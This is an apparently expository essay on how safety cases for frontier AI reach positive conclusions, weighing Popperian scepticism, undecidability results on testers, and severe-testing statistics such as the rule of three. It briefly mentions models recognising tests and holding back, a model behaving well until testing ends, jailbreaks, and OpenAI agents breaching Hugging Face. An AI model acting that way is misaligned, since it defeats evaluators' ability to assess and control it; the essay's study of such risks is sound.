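# How safety cases for AI systems reach a positive conclusion, and what sign-off rules add

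## What a safety case must show and where testing stops short

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In the United Kingdom, operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and a regulator can refuse permission to operate if it finds the case unconvincing. Since 2024, AI developers, academics and government institutes have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

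A safety case has to reach the positive conclusion that the risk is acceptable. But most of the evidence about a new AI model comes from people trying to make it do something bad and recording whether they succeeded. If they did not, they can report that they found no failure. This is different from showing that the risk is acceptable, and engineers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about what it takes to get from one to the other.

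### Claim, argument, evidence, scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the UK Ministry of Defence's definition and divides a safety case into four parts. The claim, which the paper calls the objective, states what "safe enough" means for the system. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, proofs, expert judgements and records of how the developer built the system. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds, including the model version, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long.

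Their sketch of a safety case covers a large language model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluation reports and the findings of outside testers. If later improvements take the model past a margin stated in the scope, the developer has to write a new case.

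The top claim therefore allows some risk. Nobody can show that a reactor will never hurt anyone, and British law does not require it. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the legal standard to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep reducing risk unless the money and effort needed would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In practice, society will not tolerate some risks, others are too small to bother about, and for those in between the operator must show that further reduction is impracticable or grossly disproportionate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to look for an explicit argument for why the risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

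Writers on AI tend to propose a number instead. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of keeping the chance of a catastrophe during the whole deployment period below 0.1%. That is four orders of magnitude looser than the figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because both numbers are illustrative and count different things over different periods. Nobody has settled the matter. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, lists the wording of the top claim among the things the field does not yet know how to do.

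Two further requirements make it hard to build a safety case from tests. The claim must describe an outcome, so "the developer tested the system with the best available techniques" does not qualify, even if it is true. The reviewer also presumes the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

### From reactors to language models

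Safety cases grew out of accidents. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and with it the safety case. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a formal requirement for safety cases for offshore installations. The requirement was extended to railways in 1994 and defence equipment in 1996. Previously, regulators had mostly written detailed technical rules for operators to follow. Critics said this let a company comply without understanding its own risks. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal.

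It is hard to say whether safety cases have made anything safer. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. The industries had a decent reason to adopt the method, since it seemed obviously better to write the reasoning down than to leave it in people's heads.

AI researchers borrowed the idea in 2024, and not only in the two proposals already described. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) records that the UK's institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks, the company policies for handling dangerous models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation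 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is a fair description of their current status.

Wasil and colleagues (2024) named this demand in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator lists categories of risk and sets a threshold for each, and the developer must show that its activities keep every risk below its threshold. Their example thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. They offer these numbers only as illustrations and attach no time period to them. The burden of proof matters more than the numbers, and it falls on the developer rather than on critics. The developer must make a positive case from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how it was developed, together with evidence about the company's own security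 and emergency planning.

Wasil and colleagues also quote Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights. Those flights returned safely, but that did not show that the engineers understood the erosion. Feynman argued that a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe may cause one next time, unless someone understands it completely.

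### What testers of AI models look for

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a red team (people assigned to think like attackers) works out how someone might use the model to cause a disaster. The team then designs stand-in tasks that any model able to carry out the plan could also do. The developer trains the model specifically to succeed at those tasks. If the model still fails, the developer has evidence for an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks the skill.

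Red-teaming usually means testing a model's safeguards. Testers act as hostile users and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The result is a list of the attacks that worked, which may be empty.

Alignment tests check whether a model that could deceive its users or break its developer's rules actually does so. One design, called sandwiching, puts the model between a novice and an expert. The novice's feedback trains the model to do a task the novice only half understands. The expert then checks whether the model learned the task or learned to produce wrong answers that the novice would like.

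All of these are searches for failure, where failure means anything that would defeat the safety claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into seven families, which also include formal proofs, studies of a network's internal mechanisms and data from live use. A proof that a model cannot do a certain thing would support a positive claim directly. But in 2024 Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees for frontier systems, and no result about model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Safety cases rely mostly on tests of behaviour, and an argument that rests on such tests is falsification-based, meaning that its evidence consists of attempts to show that the safety claim is false.

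The reason is how developers make these systems. An aircraft designer specifies what each part will do and then builds it. A developer trains a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and finds out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues say the older kind of safety case breaks down at this point. More critically, Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI cases present a system as safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it, and that no other safety-critical industry would accept that. An aeroplane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and its not crashing in testing is one item among many. *Safety cases explained*, an online introduction, puts the same contrast in a passenger's terms, comparing "we flew it 100 times and it never crashed" with "here is every known way it could fail, and here is what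 prevents each one".

### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model to the public but worries that it might help someone make a biological weapon. Testers write 300 requests for that kind of help. Graders judge the model's answers under a written scoring rule and mark all 300 harmless.

This is a clean result, and taken as a report it is beyond dispute: on these requests, under this scoring rule, nobody saw a failure. The developer would like to conclude that the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, quotes in a slide deck, an argument is valid only if the truth of all its premises implies the truth of its conclusion. The clean result alone implies nothing about deployment. To get there, the developer has to add at least the following:

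1. If the model had a serious flaw of this kind, these tests would very probably have exposed it.
2. The tests resemble what users will do with the model once they have it.
3. The list of dangers is complete, so that no serious one went untested.
4. The risk that remains, including the chance that the tests missed something, is acceptable.

Sensitivity comes first because an insensitive test passes unsafe systems as well as safe ones. A test may miss harmful behaviour because the testers asked clumsily, the graders overlooked a harmful answer in an unfamiliar form, or the model recognised the test and held back. The test may also be too small. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand such requests would get through all 300 without a harmful answer about three times in four. A clean result from a system whose true harm rate is unacceptable is a false pass, and the recorded result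 is the same as for a true pass.

Tests may also be unrealistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey of research, concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. One reason, according to Clymer and colleagues, is that a few testers may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than millions of users do between them. Better statistics will not fix this. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates that put a mathematical ceiling on a system's failure probability, but the ceiling applies only to a defined range of inputs, so inputs outside that range need some other protection.

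Tests also cannot cover dangers the testers did not think of. Three hundred questions about biology do not cover cyberattacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Safety arguments often omit a threat, and reviewers may not notice that it is missing. Clymer and colleagues propose that an outside team write a "risk case" against the system, which reviewers would read alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither group claims that anyone can prove a list of dangers complete.

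Sensitivity, realism and completeness are questions of fact, and we can answer them to learn how much risk could remain. More testing cannot settle whether that risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and still disagree about releasing it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk first among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee holds that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government answerable to Parliament.

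### Closure rules

A closure rule specifies what state of the evidence ends the inquiry, what may then be concluded or done, and who decides. For the chat model, the rule might be that if 300 requests from an outside laboratory produce no harmful answer, the head of safety may approve release to paying customers for six months, but a single harmful answer blocks release. This approval is the sign-off, the act by which a named person or body accepts the case and authorises deployment. A good rule also states a default for when the evidence is inconclusive, for example because the graders cannot agree on forty of the answers. Affirmative safety implies that the default is not to deploy.

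"Closure rule" is not a standard term in safety engineering. The nearest phrase in recent software work even points the other way: in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026), "assurance closure" is a continuous loop that keeps the evidence valid as the software changes. But the idea has well-established relatives:

- A stopping rule in testing fixes when the tester stops collecting data.
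- A burden of proof in law settles who loses if the evidence leaves the question open.
- A "rule of closure" in legal theory, the subject of *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos*, fills the gaps in a legal system, for instance by permitting whatever the law does not forbid.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) separates the evidence, which establishes what people know about a system, from the mechanism that turns this knowledge into permission or prohibition. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate, or stop. It also warns that if the tests were poor, a record can satisfy all the conditions and still describe an unsafe system. This applies to every closure rule. The head of safety can use a rule to decide when to sign, but the rule cannot make the 300 requests more sensitive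 or realistic.

There are four main views on whether and how the developer can get from the clean result to the conclusion. On the most sceptical view, passing tests never shows safety, and surviving 300 attempts to refute a claim shows only that those attempts failed. On the second, passing is measurable evidence if a flawed model would very probably have failed the test. Many safety engineers hold a third view, that the conclusion is justified once someone has answered every specific reason to reject it or knowingly accepted the reasons that remain. On the fourth, evidence never completes the argument by itself, and the last step is a decision made under a rule fixed before the results came in.

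## The view that passing tests never shows safety

On the most sceptical view, no number of passed tests can establish that a chat model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, however well the testers did their work. That claim covers every request anyone will ever send the model, and passing three hundred tests shows only how it handled three hundred requests.

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on the difference between proving and refuting a universal statement. Statements about single cases can never prove a universal statement, but just one can refute it by deduction. For example, a thousand white swans don't prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it.

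In *The Problem of Induction*, a section of the same book, Popper (1959) also denies that seeing a thousand white swans makes it probable that all swans are white. To reason from the swans we have seen to those we have not, we need a principle that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Logic cannot prove this principle, because we can deny it without contradicting ourselves. If we appeal to experience ("it has worked so far"), we are again reasoning from seen cases to unseen ones, so we need a second principle to support the first, a third to support the second, and so on. The same regress arises if we claim only that the conclusion is probable, because the principle that makes it probable needs the same kind of support.

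Popper calls a theory "corroborated" if it has withstood severe tests and no better theory has replaced it. The term describes only how the theory has done so far. Similarly, a test record of "300 attempts, no failures" stays true whatever the model does tomorrow, so it implies nothing about what the model will do.

A sceptic who denies that passing tests shows safety can still value testing, because tests can expose a bad system and writing them forces a developer to say what failure would look like. Popper held that a scientific law has more content the more it prohibits, and that a claim nothing could refute is not scientific. The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a similar complaint about AI. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature and time, and a rod that bends within those limits has failed. People who call a language model safe often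 have not said what they would count as unsafe.

### Salmon's objection

Somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and Wesley Salmon argued in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that Popper gives this person no rational basis for the decision. We predict by combining a general claim with present facts and deducing what follows, but many general claims fit all the facts so far. "The model never helps with weapons" and "the model never helps with weapons before March" both survived the 300 tests, but only the first implies that it won't help in April. To choose between them rationally, we need some reason to expect one to predict better than the other, and Popper himself wrote that corroboration "could not be used to predict future performance".

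Popper replied that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true. But we have to act on something, and he argued that it is rational to prefer the best-tested theory, since nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. John Watkins, defending Popper, said that someone forced to choose should take the better-corroborated hypothesis "since he has nothing else to go on".

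Salmon pointed out that someone choosing between hypotheses has plenty to go on besides corroboration. They could flip a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must mean that they have no other *rational* basis, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which was the point in dispute. The same defence would work for fortune cookies, because if no method of prediction has any rational support, no method is more rational than consulting a fortune cookie.

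Salmon also distinguished predictive content from predictive import. A "No smoking, please" sign contains no statement about the future, but it may well affect whether anyone smokes. Likewise, "this theory has passed its tests" contains no prediction, but the rule "act on theories that have passed their tests" determines which predictions people risk their lives on, so someone has to defend that rule.

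A requirement to act on the best-tested theory seems hard to defend without induction. In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Danny Frederick (2020) accepts Popper's rejection of induction but concludes that Popper was wrong to impose this requirement, because it makes sense only if we assume that the theory will go on succeeding. A consistent Popperian, he says, holds that reason permits us to act on the best-tested theory and equally permits us to act against it. Galileo, for example, built a telescope although the most advanced optics of his day ruled one out. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help a head of safety decide whether to release a model, because it permits either choice.

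John Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, sides with Salmon and argues that the idea of a severe test also relies on induction. Popper counts a pass only when the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a different result. That expectation is also a prediction about something not yet observed. Norton also reports Hans Reichenbach's argument that refutation is less purely deductive than Popper thought, because the observation that refutes a theory is only probably correct. For the chat model, that observation is a grader's judgement that an answer was harmful, which could be mistaken.

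Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence rested on his realism, the belief that the world contains regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a post on a site devoted to Popper's philosophy, replies that realism is another conjecture, which we keep as long as it withstands criticism. But this doesn't explain why surviving criticism so far is a reason to act on a conjecture now.

The bigger problem with the philosophical argument is that it would rule out all evidence from past performance. If 300 clean tests give no reason to trust the model, then a century of standing bridges gives no reason to trust steel. Yet anyone who boards an aeroplane relies on this kind of evidence. A sceptic about AI testing needs an argument specific to software, and two papers from November 2026 contain one.

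### The program that might open a safe

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who decides whether each one may run. The rule is that a program must never open the safe. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it for as long as he likes, but he must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

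Suppose the assistant submits this program: "Carry out the following search. If it ever finishes, open the safe."

If the search finishes after nine million steps, the safe opens, and anyone can check this by running the program for that many steps. If the search never finishes, the safe stays shut and the program is harmless. But however long the gatekeeper watches the search run, he sees exactly what he would have seen from a harmful program that needed one more step. To certify the program as harmless, he must certify that the search will never end.

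Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will finish. Suppose a checker could always do this. Then somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the verdict is "finishes", and stops if the verdict is "never finishes". The checker would be wrong about that program. There is also no method that certifies exactly the searches that never end. If there were, we could run it alongside the search itself. Either the search would finish or the method would certify that it never will, so the two together would form the checker that cannot exist.

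So a gatekeeper can confirm every violation by watching, but no set of checkable rules confirms every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle shows that for two other rules, checkable evidence cannot confirm every violation either. One is that a program's public report must not depend on a secret, and the other is that every customer must eventually get an answer. Under the second rule, a customer who is still waiting may get an answer at the next step, and an answer to one customer is no evidence that the next will get one.

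The troublesome programs can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unproved when he wrote. The program passed all its test runs, which lasted up to a million steps. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

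### Why a better tester does not help

Even if the tester is an AI trained on every known exploit, its failure to find a way in can't be trusted for every program, as Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. In logic, a statement that some case exists, such as "this program has an exploit," is $\Sigma_1$, and one example establishes it. A statement about all cases, such as "no exploit exists," is $\Pi_1$, and establishing it takes a proof.

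Their Proposition 1 concerns a tester with three parts. A proposer supplies candidate attacks on a program $a$, written $\pi(a,1), \pi(a,2)$ and so on. It can be a dumb list or the best model in the world, provided that a computer can run it and it always produces the next candidate. A check $R(a,w)$ runs the program against candidate $w$ for a fixed number of steps and reports whether the attack worked. A stopping rule $b(a)$ sets how many candidates to try. The tester answers "unsafe" at the first success and "no violation found" if all $b(a)$ candidates fail. The argument then goes as follows:

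1. The tester always gives an answer, because it runs a finite number of checks and each of them ends.
2. The answer "unsafe" is always right, because there is a working attack to point to.
3. All the tester's errors are therefore unsafe programs that it passed. Suppose there were only finitely many. We could list them in a table and build a second tester that looks in the table first and otherwise repeats the first tester's answer. The second tester would be right about every program.
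4. No tester is right about every program, since it could then decide whether any search ends, by judging the program that opens a safe when the search is over. So the first tester passes infinitely many unsafe programs.

This holds however good the proposer is. A better proposer finds more exploits within the same budget, but infinitely many unsafe programs still pass. Removing the stopping rule does not help either. A tester that tries every possible candidate will eventually find every exploit, but on a safe program it runs forever and never reports a result.

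Kang and Kim use the term "lucky guesser" for a system that has passed all its tests but has not been proved safe. This is the strongest form of the sceptical view, and its mathematics is correct. A closure rule such as "stop after 300 attempts and declare that no exploit exists" will be wrong about infinitely many programs, and so will any computable replacement.

### How much of this applies to a safety case

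A developer needs to be right about only one model. Undecidability means that no single procedure sorts all programs correctly, but Kang and Kim say explicitly that this does not stop anyone from proving a particular program safe. A procedure that misses infinitely many unsafe programs could be missing half of them or one in a trillion.

The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory. A real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, and in principle somebody could check them all. Kang and Kim concede that Turing's theorem strictly does not apply to such a machine, but they reply that memories run to billions of bits, so nobody will ever finish the check and some states will always go untested. This is true, but it shows only that no list of tests covers every case. Popper made the same point without Turing's theorem when he argued that no number of white swans proves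 that all swans are white.

Kang and Kim call a statement assured only when a formal derivation of it is available, and they allow no degrees of assurance. By this definition, a system that has passed ten million tests is as unassured as one that has passed ten. They can define the word this way, but the claim in a safety case is that risk is below some bound. "Fewer than one in ten such requests gets a harmful answer" is a weak claim of this type, and a single harmful answer would not refute it. If the claim were false, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be less than one in ten trillion, provided that the tests were independent and drawn from the same kind of requests. Such a run would therefore be strong evidence for the claim.

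The research group ARC tried and failed to use GPT-4 for dangerous purposes. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argued that this failure is some evidence that the task is hard, because ARC would have been more likely to succeed if it were easy. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the test was to catch a flaw if there was one.

A sceptic can still fairly object that the calculation assumes future requests will resemble the tested ones. Kang and Kim object to treating this kind of assumption about the data as an axiom. Clean results alone cannot establish the assumption, but a developer can support it in other ways, for instance by drawing test requests at random from real traffic. The assumption fails when users are attackers, because they look for the requests that the testers missed.

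Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each between 4 and 24 instructions long, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test covering only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe random programs mostly do harm early. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical" because somebody can write a program that waits longer than any fixed-length test, but chance rarely produces one.

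Pérez-Acle warns that these figures do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave, and a trained model is not a random string of instructions. A model that is merely unreliable will probably show it early, as most of his random programs did. The sceptical view is much stronger for a model that behaves well until it detects that testing is over, which works like the program that waits for a search to finish.

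### What a gatekeeper can still have

The gatekeeper can answer his question if it has a time limit. To learn whether a program opens the safe within an hour, he can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. A method that checks the code instead, and is always right, must still take roughly the whole hour on some programs. This is because a program can run that method on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that comes early enough for the program to act on it is wrong.

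Pérez-Acle tried this with eight gatekeepers, each given a program written to defeat it, at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran its program to the end was right every time, while the other seven, including one that ran its program for half the limit, were always wrong.

This helps less than it seems to for a chat model, because the safety result concerns one run on one known input, whereas the public will send inputs that nobody knows in advance. If reaching a verdict with certainty takes as many resources as the deployment itself, the process is closer to monitoring than to testing before release.

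The gatekeeper can also give up on judging everything. Let $O$ be the programs he must admit, $P$ the programs he may admit, and $A$ the programs he does admit. He does his job if

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

He can always reach a verdict if a machine can decide which programs belong to some set $A$ that includes every program he must admit and no harmful ones. For example, if he only has to admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, he can recognise them by their form, and all of them are harmless. Working systems use the same idea. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's kernel, the core of the system, only if it can prove the extension safe.

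The gatekeeper also turns away harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete sets of small finite machines, using the crudest possible list, which admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. The list never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe ones when the machines had three states, but only 47.3% when they had five. Even a better list would exclude some safe programs. For any trustworthy rulebook, somebody can write a program of about the same length that searches for its own certificate in the rulebook and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The rulebook can never certify this program, so the program never performs the operation. It is therefore harmless, but the gatekeeper has no certificate with which to admit it.

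A gatekeeper with such a list reaches the positive conclusion that everything on it is safe. He does this by admitting only programs he can reason about, and he doesn't use failed attacks as evidence.

### Proof from design

Kang and Kim describe the usual way to prove that a program never does a certain bad thing, which is to find an invariant. An invariant is a property of the program's states that is true at the start and stays true after every step, and the bad thing cannot happen while it is true.

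A lift controller, for example, must never move the lift with its doors open. The invariant is "if the lift is moving, the doors are closed", which rules out that failure. It holds at first because the lift starts at rest. No step breaks it, because every instruction that starts the motor first checks that the doors are closed and locks them, and every instruction that opens the doors first checks that the lift has stopped. A reader can check each of these points from the code, without running the program. Together they cover every possible run, however long, because a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves always holds.

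This answers Popper's complaint because the universal statement about the program follows by deduction from how the program works, not by inference from a sample of runs. Programmers have proved an operating-system kernel and a compiler correct by this method. But someone has to be able to read the code step by step, and nobody can yet read a large trained network that way. Kang and Kim advise building a system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than looking for a proof after building it. The proof might then cover the software around the model even if the model itself stays opaque.

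Even a finished proof leaves some risk, and Kang and Kim say that it can sit in four places:

- **The verifier.** The software that checks the proof may accept a bad one. Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several such faults in 2026, some of which OpenAI's models had helped to find.
- **The theory.** The axioms behind the proof may contradict each other, in which case they prove everything. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But this is one old assumption that every proof in the theory shares, and logicians have studied it for a century.
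- **The definitions.** The formal statement may not mean what people wanted it to mean. A proof that the lift never moves with its doors open does not help a passenger if the programmer defined "open" as "fully open".
- **The match with the world.** The proof describes a mathematical model of the system, and the deployed system may be able to do things that the model cannot. Kang and Kim put the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents under this heading.

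Even a proof of safety depends on testing, because no derivation shows that a model fits the machine it describes. Somebody has to compare the two by inspecting the machine, trying it out and looking for differences. If a search that finds no differences is no evidence of a fit, then a proof does not show that any deployed system is safe either, and nobody has ever had good reason to trust a lift. If it is some evidence, then a search that finds no harmful answers can also be evidence of safety, and the disagreement is about how strong that evidence is.

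## The view that passing a demanding test is evidence of safety

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that failing to find an error can be good evidence that the error is absent. For this, the test must have had a very high probability of detecting the error if it existed (Mayo 2004).

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give the example of a student who scores very high on a difficult exam. If students who had not mastered the material would almost never score that high, the score is good evidence that this student has mastered it. On an exam that nearly everyone passes, the same score would mean very little. In their definition, a claim $H$ passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

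1. The result agrees with $H$.
2. If $H$ were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with $H$ less well.

The probability in condition 2 is the severity of the pass. It measures how well the claim has been tested, not how probable the claim is.

The principle has a weak half and a strong half, both quoted in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023). The weak half is that passing a test is poor evidence for a claim if the test could hardly have found a flaw. The strong half is that passing is evidence for the claim if the test was very capable of finding flaws. Popper could accept the weak half, but he denied that a good test record is a reason to rely on a claim.

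Mayo and Spanos use induction openly. A test is good only if someone can show that it rarely errs, and they say that showing this requires induction. Norton's complaint against Popper, that severe tests need induction, therefore does not count against them, but they have no answer for a reader who rejects induction altogether.

### Absence of evidence

Statisticians often warn that failing to find evidence of an effect does not show that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation reported with the trial called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100. With so few, they had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data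 were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

Their mistake was to draw a conclusion from a test that would have missed the difference 95% of the time. But Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that if a test is very likely to detect any effect large enough to matter, failing to find one is evidence that there is no such effect. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the standard theory of hypothesis testing, made a similar point in the 1950s. Mayo and Spanos report that he called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it, but saw the matter very differently if the test had a better than 95% chance of detecting an error of the size that mattered.

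The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Mayo and Spanos give the example of Ms Rosy, who tests whether some average, such as the level of lead in a population's blood, is above 12. Her sample of 100 people averages 12.3, below the 12.4 needed for a significant excess, and she infers that the true average is at most 12.1. But even if it were slightly higher than that, she would get a sample average of 12.3 or less about 84% of the time, so her inference has a severity of only 0.16. The claim that the true average is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997, because an average above 13 would almost certainly have given her a higher reading.

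### Attacking the claim that the model is dangerous

Testers of the chat model could start from the hypothesis that it is safe and look for evidence against it. If they sent it only ten easy requests, they would probably find no such evidence and keep the hypothesis. This method favours a developer who tests as little as possible.

The remedy is to attack the opposite hypothesis, that the harm rate is at least 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, each test would have a 99% chance of coming back clean, and the chance of 299 clean results in a row from independent tests would be

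$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

If the harm rate is 1%, a clean run of 299 tests has less than a 5% chance, and at any higher rate the chance is smaller. By the usual statistical standard, we can therefore reject the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1% and conclude that it is below 1%. So a failed search for harmful answers can support a positive claim about the model. The developer with 300 clean tests can make this claim, provided that the tests were independent.

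A developer who stops after 50 clean tests can't claim that the model's harm rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would pass 50 tests about 60% of the time. Running fewer tests therefore no longer helps the developer, who bears the burden of proof, as affirmative safety requires. One harmful answer in 300 tests would also be too many to reject the hypothesis that the rate is 1% or more, since a model with a 1% rate would do that well or better about 20% of the time. This result would not show that the hypothesis is true, but the developer would have to either test further, under rules that account for repeated testing, or drop the claim.

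The hypothesis to attack depends on which mistake is worse. Mayo gives the example of testing whether a body of water is warmer than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. If missing an increase is the more serious error, Mayo suggests attacking the hypothesis that the water is at or above 150 degrees.

Medical researchers do the same when they want to show that two treatments work equally well. In an equivalence trial, they fix the smallest difference that would matter, then try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains the method with invented data on whether a stag's heart rate differs between walking and rutting, treating a difference under 10 beats per minute as too small to matter. One test rejects a difference of more than 10 beats in one direction ($p = 0.003$), and another rejects it in the other ($p = 0.01$).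 Together they show that any difference is too small to matter. With a second set of data, one of the tests gives $p = 0.437$, so the researcher has to collect more. An ordinary test for a difference gives $p = 0.245$ for both datasets, so it can't distinguish a negligible difference from inconclusive data.

A non-inferiority trial needs only one of these two tests, because it aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. A safety claim has the same form, since it doesn't matter if the model is safer than required. *Confirming the Null* (2024) argues that a theory passes a severe test in Mayo's sense if its error stays within a strict enough margin in such a test. But someone has to decide what margin is acceptable, because statistics doesn't supply it. If users send the chat model a thousand weapons requests a day, a harm rate just under 1% allows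 nearly ten harmful answers a day.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies the reversal to algorithms that help to select students. Such an algorithm might really be predicting an applicant's gender or race rather than their success. Coston therefore starts from the hypothesis that the algorithm predicts gender or race at least as well as it predicts success, and tries to reject it. In the admissions example, Coston could reject this hypothesis for gender but not for race. The result for race is inconclusive, so it doesn't justify claiming that the algorithm isn't predicting race.

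### The rule of three

Doctors have a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, and $n$ is more than about 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is $3/n$. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out only death rates above 3%.

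The 3 comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$. When $p$ is small, the solution is close to $-\ln(0.05)/n$, and $-\ln(0.05)$ is 2.996. For 300 clean tests, the rule gives 1%, as before.

The result is an upper limit, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety staff, explains that regulators require the rule for side effects that nobody saw in trials, and warns that it can overstate their frequency. The limit also depends on somebody noticing the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked before interpreting a count of zero.

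### What a clean benchmark is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Kaur thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected, and tries to calculate which claims a clean result supports.

The calculation compares a dangerous model with harm rate $p_u$ and an acceptable model with a lower rate $p_s$. Kaur usually sets $p_s$ at half of $p_u$, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run of $n$ tests is the probability of that run from the dangerous model, divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

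$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

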